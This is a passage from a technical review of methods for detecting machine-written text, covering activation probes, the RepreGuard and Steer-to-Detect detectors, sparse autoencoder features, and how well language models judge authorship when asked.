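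- **From news to chats.** If both variances are 1 in the news, the weights are 2 and 0.5. On the chats, the machine-written messages then score 2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5 relative to the human ones, which is the wrong way round.
- **From chats to news.** If A varies much more in the chats, with a variance of 5, and B has a variance of 1, the weights are −0.2 and 1. On the news, the machine-written texts score −0.2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 higher, which is weak but correct.

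The reversal appears to come from the texts. Laubrock repeated the test with a larger set of news articles, some from the Austrian daily *Der Standard* and others written by Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. A word n-gram classifier trained on these articles also ordered the chats the wrong way round, with a d′ of −0.53, as did a character n-gram classifier (−0.55) and a probe on the activations of OLMo 2 (−0.44). The size of the effect depends on the model and the training texts. When Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 probe on the original 14 articles, its d′ on the chats was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero.

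In these chats, the models' messages had more verbs and adverbs and longer sentences, while the students' had more adjectives, proper nouns and long words. On a formality score based on long words and capitalised nouns, the machine texts were less formal than the human ones in the chats and the news, but more formal in the textbook summaries. Formality could therefore mislead a probe trained on textbook summaries and applied to chats. It can't explain the reversal between news and chats, so other cues must be responsible.

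Laubrock concludes that no single authorship direction holds across text types. This accurately describes what these probes found, but it is a little too strong as a claim about the models, because a probe uses whatever best separates its training texts. A weaker signal common to all genres could exist alongside stronger ones specific to news, and the positive transfer from chats to news is consistent with this. Training a probe on several genres at once should favour the common signal, since cues that reverse between genres would partly cancel out.

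### RepreGuard

The detector in *RepreGuard* (2025) follows that recipe in one of its tests. It uses a language model as an *observer*, which reads texts by people and by other models and gets no question about who wrote them. The usual observer is Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure has five steps:

1. The observer reads pairs of texts, one human and one machine-written. The researchers record its activations at every layer, over the later part of each text.
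2. At each layer, they subtract the activations for the human text from those for the machine-written text.
3. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This gives one direction p for each layer.
4. For a new text, they project the activations at every token onto these directions and take the average over all L layers and n tokens:

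   score = (1/nL) Σⱼ Σₗ hₗ(tⱼ) · pₗ

5. They call the text machine-written if its score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the one that gives the largest gap between correct detections and false alarms on the training texts.

The last tokens of a text are the most useful for identifying authorship. Results were best when the researchers took the directions from the final tenth of each text, changed little when they used up to about the final 60 percent, and fell sharply beyond that. Activations near the end can reflect all the preceding text, whereas in roughly the first 20 tokens the observer's activations looked nearly the same for human and machine-written texts.

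The data come from DetectRL, a benchmark of scientific abstracts, news, stories and Yelp reviews, with 2,800 pairs for each of the four domains. The machine-written texts are by ChatGPT, Claude Instant, Google's PaLM and Llama 2 70B, all from 2022 or 2023. The researchers trained on 512 pairs and tested on 1,000.

When the training and test texts came from the same generator, RepreGuard had an average AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Binoculars, which uses a model's output probabilities. On texts from generators not used in training, RepreGuard averaged 0.93, while a fine-tuned classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, averaged 0.81. The gap was widest on texts by Claude Instant. With PaLM texts as the training data, RepreGuard scored 0.91 on the Claude Instant texts, compared with 0.73 for the RoBERTa classifier and 0.61 for Binoculars. But Binoculars was the best of the three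 on texts by PaLM. Asking a language model directly who wrote a text gave results close to chance.

To measure performance on unseen domains, the researchers trained on three of the four domains and tested on the fourth. RepreGuard averaged 0.92 and Binoculars 0.89. Short texts were harder, with an AUC of 0.84 at 64 tokens and 0.93 at 256. Length is probably also part of the reason Laubrock's 25-word messages were difficult.

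Binoculars' reported AUC on Claude Instant's texts ranges from 0.57 to 0.74 depending on the training set. It should be the same for every training set, because in this comparison Binoculars learns only a threshold from the training texts, and an AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The variation could arise if the researchers computed the AUCs from final yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. The figures would then depend on how well the threshold works for a new generator as well as how well the scores separate the texts, and the true AUCs would generally be higher.

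### Steer-to-Detect

RepreGuard leaves the observer model unchanged, while *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) alters it slightly to move human and machine text further apart. It adds the same vector v to the activations at one intermediate layer (layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B) at every token of every text, and the later layers process the changed activations as usual. The method then averages the resulting activations over the last quarter of the tokens and the last eight layers, and scales this average to length 1 to give a vector f.

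The method also keeps one typical direction for human texts, μ₀, and one for machine-written texts, μ₁. The probability that a machine wrote the text is

P(machine) = exp(β μ₁ · f) / [exp(β μ₀ · f) + exp(β μ₁ · f)]

where β controls how sharply the probability responds. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β μ₁ · f) turns this into σ(β (μ₁ − μ₀) · f), which is a linear probe with weights β (μ₁ − μ₀) and no constant. The new element is v. During training, small steps adjust v to raise the probability of the correct labels, while μ₀ and μ₁ follow the averages of their groups. No other part of the observer changes.

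Adding the same vector to every text can help because the later layers are not linear, so the effect depends on the text. If they were linear, all texts would shift by the same amount and the distances between them would not change. In a test on 512 new pairs, steering moved the human texts by an average of 1.67 toward the human end of μ₁ − μ₀, and the machine-written texts by 0.39 toward the machine end.

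For the final verdict, Liang and Li choose a threshold that at most a fraction α of a separate set of human texts exceeds. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true rate of false alarms then differs from α by no more than

√(log(2/δ) / 2n) + 1/n

where n is the number of human texts in that set. With 1,000 texts and 95 percent confidence this comes to about 4.4 percentage points, so a detector that aims at 1 percent could still wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts within the guarantee. In practice it did much better. With a target of 1 percent, the actual rates were between 0.8 and 1.3 percent on four test sets. The proof assumes that the new human texts come from the same population as the old ones, and a change of genre breaks that assumption.

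On DetectRL, Steer-to-Detect had an AUC of at least 0.98 even when it was trained on one generator and tested on another. Liang and Li also reran RepreGuard, training on ChatGPT and testing on Claude Instant, and report an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.85 in the original paper. This fits the suspicion that the original figures are not ordinary AUCs. Steer-to-Detect's advantage on this benchmark is therefore modest, and is mainly that it catches more machine-written texts when the false-alarm rate must be low.

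A newer benchmark is much harder. OpAI-Bench contains abstracts, essays, news and reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B wrote or revised. These are AUCs on the texts by GPT-5.4:

| Training generator | Steer-to-Detect | RepreGuard | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Training-free detectors such as Binoculars scored between 0.44 and 0.60 on the same texts. RepreGuard evidently works less well on text from current models than on text from 2023 models, even when it is trained on the generator it is tested on.

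Steer-to-Detect alters the model that reads the text, so its success alone is weak evidence of what an unaltered model encodes. Liang and Li also fitted logistic regressions to the same pooled activations without steering, and tested them on human documents in which an AI had edited about half, three quarters or all of the sentences. On unseen generators, these regressions reached AUCs of 0.87, 0.96 and 0.96, compared with 0.90, 0.96 and 0.97 for Steer-to-Detect. Most of the information was therefore already accessible in the unaltered model.

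Both detectors depend heavily on the choice of observer, and model size doesn't explain the differences. RepreGuard scored 0.94 with Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, 0.77 with Gemma 7B and 0.50, or chance, with GPT-Neo 2.7B. A poor result with one method is weak evidence that a model lacks the information, since Steer-to-Detect reached 0.82 with the same GPT-Neo model. RepreGuard may have failed there because principal component analysis finds the direction in which the differences between texts vary most, which need not be the direction that best separates human from machine text. Likewise, Steer-to-Detect scored only 0.77 with Gemma 2 9B, but Laubrock's probes worked well on the later Gemma 3 models.

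### Do the detectors contradict the reversal?

Liang and Li offer little evidence on whether detection works across genres, because their tests on new data change the generator but keep the genres the same. They suggest that their detector may need adapting to new domains. Laubrock's result may conflict with *RepreGuard*, whose detector scored 0.92 on domains it had not trained on.

The two results are compatible because RepreGuard's test was easier in several ways. RepreGuard trained on three genres at once, so a cue that reverses between them would have gained little weight. Laubrock's probe trained on a single genre, with one human author. The same four generators wrote RepreGuard's training and test texts, so any habits that a generator keeps across genres could help. In Laubrock's corpora, GPT-5.4 wrote all the machine-written news, but both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the machine-written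 chats. The DetectRL test texts are also much longer, averaging about 267 tokens, and the models that wrote Laubrock's chats were instructed to sound like friends or family in a private conversation.

*RepreGuard* shows that some directions work across several genres, which Laubrock's conclusion might seem to rule out. But such a direction could simply reflect a style that the assistants of 2023 shared. Neither *RepreGuard* nor *Steer-to-Detect* compares its detector with a word n-gram classifier, the baseline that matched the probes in Laubrock's study, so it is unclear how much of either detector's success comes from word choice.

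EditLens, the detector trained on AI-edited English text, showed a similar pattern on Laubrock's German corpora, with an AUC of 0.99 on the textbook summaries, 0.73 on the newspaper segments and 0.57 on the chats. A detector can therefore transfer almost perfectly to one genre in a new language while performing only slightly above chance on another.

Two fairly simple experiments would help settle the matter. One is to train RepreGuard and a word n-gram classifier on news alone and test both on informal writing. The other is to train Laubrock's probe on the news and the textbook summaries together and see whether it still ranks the chats backwards. If it ranked them correctly and a word-count classifier trained on the same texts did not, that would be the first good evidence of a general authorship signal that goes beyond vocabulary.

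## Which learned features carry the authorship signal?

A probe gives each text a single score that may combine many cues, so researchers can't tell from its success which properties of the text it relies on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the same activations into thousands of features that people can inspect one at a time. The two main studies that use SAEs to look for signs of machine authorship both examine Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The most informative features respond to particular words, formatting and habits of style, and neither study shows that any of them represents machine authorship itself.

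### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, because the model represents more properties than it has neurons. An SAE therefore has many more features than the activation has numbers. For Gemma 2 2B, both studies use SAEs that turn an activation of 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features.

The *encoder* computes the features f from an activation x:

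f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights and b_enc a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, plus a constant. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

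‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much it counts. (The SAEs for Gemma use a variant of this recipe.)

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together reconstruct the activation with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third reconstructs it alone with a strength of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is smaller for the third feature alone because the total strength is lower.

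This could show what a probe has picked up. If a linear probe has weights w, its score on the rebuilt activation is, apart from the probe's own constant,

w · x̂ = w · b_dec + Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Each term of the sum is one feature's contribution, so a researcher can list the largest contributions and read the texts in which those features activate. But researchers have mostly trained a new classifier on the features instead of breaking down an existing probe.

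In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a single feature in Gemma 2 9B that separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82. When they inspected it, they found that it fired mainly on full stops. They had read the activations only at the last token, and because of how the dataset was prepared, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

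An ordinary probe would have led to the same discovery. A logistic regression probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text also responded most to punctuation. Across 113 classification tasks, adding SAE-based probes to the standard methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs are useful here mainly because their features are convenient to inspect.

### General and specific features

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the COLING dataset, a large collection of texts by humans and about 40 models, from early ones such as T0 to GPT-4o. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 2B, computed sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at every second layer, and summed each feature's values over all tokens. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on these sums to tell human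 and machine text apart.

The features worked better than the raw activations, and those from layer 16 generalized best to new data. Between 1 and 2 percent of the features accounted for 90 percent of the classifier's gains. SAEs for two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 160M, did comparably well on familiar kinds of text but noticeably worse on new ones.

Kuznetsov and colleagues closely studied the features that mattered most to the classifier, along with the best single feature for each domain and each generator. A single feature can serve as a detector if texts are classified as machine-written when its value exceeds a threshold. In most cases, it was nearly enough to check whether the feature was active at all.

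Features 3608 and 4645 worked across many domains and generators, so the researchers call them general. But they did worse than chance on texts by the older Flan and T0 models, so they seem to reflect something newer models have in common rather than machine authorship in general. Other features were narrower. Feature 8264 was almost perfect for GPT-3.5 and later GPT models, feature 12390 worked best on scientific abstracts, and feature 4560 worked best on Reddit posts. Feature 14919 identified the Bloom models but was also sensitive to sentence length and unusually long ellipses.

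To find out what the features mean, the researchers read the texts in which they were strongest. They also steered Gemma along each feature's direction while it wrote, up or down, by as much as four times the feature's highest value in a set of reference texts. GPT-4o then compared the altered texts with the originals and described the change. The two methods often gave different answers:

| Feature | Where it fires, according to the researchers | Effect of steering it up, according to GPT-4o |
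|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Misplaced numbers, brackets and characters | Overly complex sentences |
| 4645 | Long stories made of common phrases | More assertive claims |
| 6513 | Informal, opinionated speech | Unnecessary background |
| 14953 | Advice addressed to "you" | Formal, academic tone |

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, provides a third interpretation, linking feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and feature 4645 to diabetes. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider their own interpretations broader and more relevant, but the steered texts don't always support GPT-4o's descriptions. With feature 14953 turned up, Gemma wrote that the first person to walk on the Moon was "an international organization that you should contact", which sounds like advice and hardly like academic prose. With feature 6513 turned up, it called Neil Armstrong a cool guy.

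Steering also changes the feature at every token, whereas in real texts it fires on only a few, so strong steering may produce effects the feature doesn't normally have. Reading a feature's top texts can also mislead. In *Initial experiments using SAEs to help detect AI generated text*, Scher (2024) first thought that a feature in GPT-2 Small was related to attacks and security, but decided a few weeks later that it probably responded to grammatical mistakes.

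### A detector made of readable features

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector whose verdicts people can check. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune Gemma 2 2B to tell machine-written from human-written text.
2. Train SAEs on the fine-tuned model's activations at layers 7, 13, 17 and 22.
3. Have another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, describe each feature from ten text snippets. Then give it only the description and have it guess how strongly the feature fires in 50 snippets. The correlation between the guesses and the true values is the description's score.
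4. Discard features whose description scores below a threshold, such as 0.7. Fit a logistic regression to the highest value that each remaining feature reaches in a text, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

The researchers also built two versions from Gemma without fine-tuning it. One uses publicly available SAEs, and the other trains those SAEs further on texts from the detection dataset. These are the AUCs after training on COLING:

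| Classifier | Held-out texts like the training data | COLING test set | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, opaque | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Features of fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Features of original Gemma, public SAEs | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Features of original Gemma, SAEs trained further | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and function words | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

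The opaque detector was best on texts like its training data, but on the COLING test set it did worse than the original Gemma's features. Fine-tuning probably made the model rely on peculiarities of the training texts. The readable detectors also use few features. In a typical COLING text, 42 features with nonzero weight fired in the fine-tuned version and 107 in the version with public SAEs.

In the version with public SAEs, the researchers trained only the logistic regression, so its success is good evidence that an ordinary language model's activations carry information about authorship across many genres and generators. It's less clear that the features carry more information than word counts do, since the baseline in the last row leaves out most vocabulary. Scher's test on scientific abstracts did include word and phrase counts, which reached 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 94.4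 percent for the SAE features.

### What an audit of the features found

Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on peer reviews from two machine learning conferences, with one set of machine-written reviews by GPT-4o and another by Llama 3.1 70B. Every classifier was almost perfect on the generator it had trained on, even the one that counted grammar and punctuation. That suggested shortcuts, so the researchers looked at the features with the largest effects. The table gives the number of reviews in which some of them fired:

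| What the feature fires on | Human reviews | Machine-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 (GPT-4o) |
| An opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 (Llama) |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 (Llama) |
| "Seem" or "seems", to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 (Llama) |

Such habits can be specific to one generator. Features from the Gemma model fine-tuned on Llama's reviews had an AUC of 1.00 on new Llama reviews but only 0.83 on reviews by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Features from the original Gemma, with a classifier trained on the same Llama reviews, still reached 0.98 on the Gemini reviews.

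In the COLING data, the strongest signs of human authorship in one version of the detector were a comma after a line break and the zero in "URL_0", a placeholder for a web address. Kuznetsov and colleagues had already noticed that human texts in this dataset often have commas after line breaks, probably because of how its compilers processed the texts. These features help identify human texts in COLING but have nothing to do with how people write.

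The "seem" feature reflects a real difference between human reviewers and Llama. But it tracks hedging, and a confident reviewer may never write "seems". Hedging also isn't always a sign of human authorship. A feature for "might" counted toward GPT-4o in the detector built on the original Gemma, but toward a human author in the one built on the fine-tuned model. A feature's weight depends on which other features are in the classifier, so its sign alone is weak evidence of who uses the word more.

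Perhaps the best candidate for an authorship feature is the one that most strongly indicates machine authorship in the version with further-trained SAEs. According to its description, it fires on phrases that AI models use to decline personal questions, such as "As an AI language model". But it also fired on "Please note that" in a Llama 3 answer about a newborn's blood test, where it contributed 2.10 of the 3.10 points in favour of AI. It seems to respond more broadly to assistants' stock phrases, and a person writing a medical leaflet might use the same phrases.

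### How to recognise a genuine authorship feature

A genuine authorship feature would have to activate on machine-written text across genres and generators, including generators that write unlike today's assistants. It would also have to stay inactive on human text written in a style typical of machines. The second condition is harder, and testing it requires human texts that match the machine-written ones in formality, hedging and formatting.

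Laubrock found that properties that mark machine-written texts in one corpus can mark human-written texts in another. An authorship feature would respond to these properties differently from a style feature. If formality were one of them, a formality feature would respond to formal wording in both corpora. An authorship feature would have to respond to formal wording in one genre and informal wording in another, much as a feature for French must respond to many different words.

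The features described so far don't meet these conditions. The general features fail on Flan and T0, and one of the texts with an exceptionally high value for feature 14953 is a wikiHow article written by a person. Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite machine-written reviews using a list of the features that had led to their detection. After up to three rounds of rewriting, which changed 12 percent of the words on average, the detector fine-tuned on Llama's reviews misclassified 97 percent of the reviews it had previously caught. When Gemini was told only to make the reviews sound human, the detector misclassified 0.6 percent. The rewritten reviews were still machine-written, so the features must have been tracking wording. Another version of the detector misclassified only about 22 percent after three rounds.

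None of this rules out an authorship feature, partly because the method could easily miss one. Gemini saw only about 20 tokens on either side of the place where a feature was strongest, and was asked which word or concept the feature responded to. If a feature depended on the whole text, Gemini might describe it by the word where it was strongest, or describe it so poorly that the researchers discarded it. Discarding poorly described features lowered AUC on the COLING test set from 0.942 to 0.882 for the version with public SAEs, but hardly lowered it for the version with further-trained SAEs. Even a description with a high score can be inaccurate. In an informal check by Dugan and colleagues, about half the descriptions were too broad to some degree.

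An SAE may also split one concept into several features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French. Similarly, a model could have separate features for machine-written news and machine-written reviews, and none for machine-written text in general.

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, found that the directions from human to machine-written text were broadly aligned across most of the DetectRL subsets they compared, with Reddit differing most. They interpret this as an approximately shared direction for machine-generated text, whereas Laubrock found none that held across text types. But a style common to DetectRL's generators could produce the same alignment. Researchers could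 help tell the two explanations apart by breaking the shared direction down into SAE features and checking whether the largest ones also fire on human texts in that style.

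## Do a model's answers about authorship use what it encodes?

When asked, the best current models can tell machine-written from human text about as well as purpose-built detectors, so their answers must use some of the information about authorship in their activations. But the only detailed comparison of such answers with probes used much smaller open models. Their answers mostly failed to reflect the information that probes could extract, and some ranked the texts in the wrong order.

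### How well models answer now

Desai and colleagues tested 72 models from 13 developers, released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model read one document at a time, without tools or examples, and judged separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. It listed its observations with quotations, weighed them, and then estimated the share that came from AI. A share of at least 0.5 counted as a verdict of "AI". All models judged the same 860 documents, which include essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The table shows how often some of them were right about the prose, in percent:

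| Model | Human ideas, human prose | AI ideas, human prose | AI ideas, AI prose | Human ideas, AI prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100 | 100 | 96.5 | 81.2 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6 | 100 | 96.5 | 78.6 | 93.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 98.7 | 76.0 | 95.1 | 61.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (open) | 99.6 | 70.0 | 89.5 | 51.4 | 77.6 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55 percent, barely more than the 50 percent a model would get by always answering "human". GPT-5.2, from late 2025, averaged 75 percent. On the first three kinds of document, Fable 5.2 averaged 98.8 percent and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, averaged 97.5 percent.

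Even the best models did clearly worse on AI prose with human ideas. Part of the shortfall comes from the labels, because Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, however lightly. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits change a median of 2 percent of the words, so calling such a text human seems reasonable. The open models also did poorly on human prose with AI ideas. There are only 50 such documents, but the pattern suggests that these models' answers about who wrote the prose depend partly on its content.

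Ten models also judged a larger collection of 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by humans as machine-written and Pangram flagged none, while both identified 97 percent of the fully AI-generated texts. Carbon also flagged 0.5 percent of 812 more recent news articles that Pangram classifies as human-written, though a few of those may be machine-written. Memorised test data probably doesn't explain the high scores, since accuracy on 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs was at most 3.4 percent lower than on the fiction in the main collection.

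Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, compared three generations of models. They took 1,000 human texts and had 15 models write a counterpart to each, typically 150 to 300 words long. The same 15 models then judged all the texts, which produced 233,428 usable verdicts. In this table, the rate of missed machine texts is an average over the three generations of writers:

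| Judging models | Human texts called machine-written | Machine texts called human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 13.0% | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 36.5% | 42.5% | 60.5% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 8.9% | 93.7% |

The oldest models called nearly everything human, and the middle generation often accused people. This could look like a mere change of bias. One way to check is to compute sensitivity from the two error rates, with

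d′ = z(share of machine texts caught) − z(share of human texts flagged)

The averages in the table give a d′ of about 0.2, 0.5 and 3.1. These figures are rough because the rates are averaged over several models, but they show that the newest models do separate the two kinds of text better. Newer machine-written texts are also harder to detect. The 2026 models missed 13.4 percent of one another's texts, compared with 6 to 7 percent of older models' texts, and were not consistently better at detecting their own.

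Models' explanations are weak evidence of what their answers depend on. Claude Opus 5.5 argued in 9.5 percent of its explanations for fully human texts that a date showed the text was older than language models. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents with dates, at most four of the model's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. In a sample that Yuan and colleagues analysed, the older model Mixtral mentioned coherence or transitions in 83 percent of its explanations when it correctly identified a machine-written text and in 86 percent when it failed to identify one.

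### Where the answers fail

Laubrock also asked the six small open models from the probe experiments for a one-word answer. The table gives the d′ of their answer scores (the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human") before and after post-training, with the same prompt:

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
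| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| *Median probe* | *1.35* | *2.66* | *3.70* |

(The 0.39 for OLMo 3 is unreliable because the model gave the two answer words only about 30 percent of its probability.)

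Most of the answers are near chance, and several are clearly below it. The value of −1.01 for Qwen3 8B corresponds to an AUC of 0.24, so the model scores a human-written newspaper segment as more AI-like than a machine-written one about three times out of four.

Commercial models also had trouble with the chat messages. In the pilot study, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified the messages using five different prompts. No model labeled more than 16 percent of the machine-written messages as AI with any prompt, even though GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had written them.

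But the models also rated their confidence, and these ratings show that the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.6's ratings had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. With the best prompt, they ranked the messages at least as well as the human readers did (AUC 0.82), but the model still called nearly all the messages human. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, so they tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than machine-written ones.

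### A biased threshold cannot reverse the order

A model answers "AI" if its answer score is above zero and "human" if it is below. Here are invented scores for four texts, from a model that is only biased and from one that also has the order wrong:

| Text | Biased | Biased and reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Human 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Machine 1 | −2 | −4 |
| Machine 2 | −1 | −3 |

Both models answer "human" four times and get half the texts right. Adding 2.5 to every score makes the biased model perfect. The same correction makes the reversed model wrong about every text. No other constant would help, because for a machine text with score m, a human text with score h and any constant c,

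m + c > h + c exactly when m > h

AUC and d′ depend only on how the scores of machine-written texts compare with those of human-written texts, so a bias toward one answer doesn't change them. A negative d′ means that properties typical of machine-written texts push the score toward "human".

A bias toward one answer can be enough to hide much of what a model encodes. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the tiny model Qwen3 0.6B whether the conclusions of 1,200 logic problems followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

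Most of that information reached the output. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" (the same kind of score as in the authorship tests) had an AUC of 0.89. But the average score was 4.6 standard deviations too high, so the model preferred "yes" for every problem. Subtracting one fitted number from the score raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent on kinds of problem that Villuri and colleagues had not used for the fit. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It lowered the average score to about zero, changed the ranking of the problems little, and raised accuracy to 82 percent.

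This account fits Opus 4.6 in the pilot study well, but it can't explain the negative values in Laubrock's table. Villuri and colleagues found a similar limit. When they had a larger model answer with arbitrary letters ("B" for a valid conclusion, "A" for an invalid one), its scores had an AUC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. The ranking was almost perfectly backwards, so shifting the threshold could not correct it.

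Laubrock also moved the threshold by telling the models that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts were by AI. A higher stated share made the models more inclined to answer "AI", except where they already gave nearly every text the same answer. The stated share changed d′ by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. So bias and order can be changed separately in these models, at least approximately.

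A model may have a negative d′ because it applies the same idea of AI style to every genre. The negative score doesn't prove that the model represents authorship correctly and then gives the opposite answer. Only the textbook summaries are more formal when a machine wrote them, so a model that treats formality as a sign of AI would do best on those and worse on the chats and the news. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B show roughly this pattern.

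To see which cues the models used, Laubrock measured 34 properties of the chat messages, such as word length and the share of nouns. One regression used these properties to predict true authorship, and another used them to predict a model's answer scores. If the model weighted the properties correctly, the two sets of predictions would have a correlation close to 1. In the post-trained Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was between −0.49 and −0.61. These models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and difficult prose as signs of AI, although the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives than the AI's.

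Laubrock suggests that these models have an outdated stereotype of AI writing, which matches the stiff prose of earlier assistants but not that of current models that imitate a group chat. This is plausible, but the analysis is correlational, and OLMo 2 doesn't fit the explanation, since after fine-tuning its answers weighted the cues in roughly the right direction.

### Why do the frontier models do better?

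The studies differ in many ways, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. The number of parameters is probably not the main reason their results differ. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, got only 48.5 percent right in Yuan and colleagues' test because it labeled almost every text human, whereas Qwen3.8, with 27 billion, got 78 percent right in Desai and colleagues' test. Yuan and colleagues recorded only the older model's verdicts, so it may have ranked the texts better than its accuracy suggests. A model's generation seems to matter more than its size. But no model in either study has a stated size below 27 billion parameters, so a current model with 8 billion might still fail.

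Newer models have also had more opportunity to learn what AI writing looks like. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31 percent of good-quality web text from August 2026 is AI-generated. They suggest that training on such text improves detection, which is reasonable but untested.

Newer models usually reason in writing before they answer, but Laubrock read the answer from the probabilities of the next word and, where a model would normally reason first, left its reasoning empty. Villuri and colleagues found that letting Qwen3 0.6B reason at length raised its accuracy on the logic problems to 90 percent, well above what correcting the threshold achieved. Accuracy also rose when Desai and colleagues had their models list observations before the verdict. A model that writes "this paragraph ends in a neat aphorism" can use that sentence as evidence in the rest of its answer, even if it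 would have missed the cue when answering in one word. A direct test would be to have one open model judge Laubrock's texts with and without reasoning and compare both sets of answers with the same probes.

The difficulty of the texts explains much of the pilot result. Claude Opus 4.6 caught at most 14 percent of its own messages in the pilot, while Opus 4.7, released ten weeks later, got about 96 percent right in the study by Yuan and colleagues. Ten weeks of development seems unlikely to account for that difference. The chats are very short, and their writers were told to sound like friends or family, whereas the documents in Desai and colleagues' collection average 751 words. But text length can't explain why the small models also failed on the textbook summaries, which simple word counts classified almost perfectly.

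Language may partly explain the difference in results. The near-zero false-alarm rates apply only to English, because Desai and colleagues excluded other languages over concerns about machine translation. AI text can be detected in German, as the word counts show, but a model may have learned what AI writing is like mainly from English examples. Laubrock used only German prompts to ask about authorship.

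Laubrock also tried a paraphrase of the prompt and a version with the question before the text, and results for individual models changed considerably. With all three prompts, however, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 answered below chance on the chats.

### What post-training changed

Post-training made the answers of Laubrock's models worse on average. In the table, d′ fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the mean change over the six models was −0.34 (95 percent confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Across all three prompts, the mean change was −0.29. But only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and corpus declined with every prompt. The decline also can't be a general effect of post-training, because the frontier models that answer so well have gone through a great deal of it.

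Intermediate versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus are public, so Laubrock could see when the decline happened. On the textbook summaries, the decline was complete after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and then stayed near zero. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, added little.

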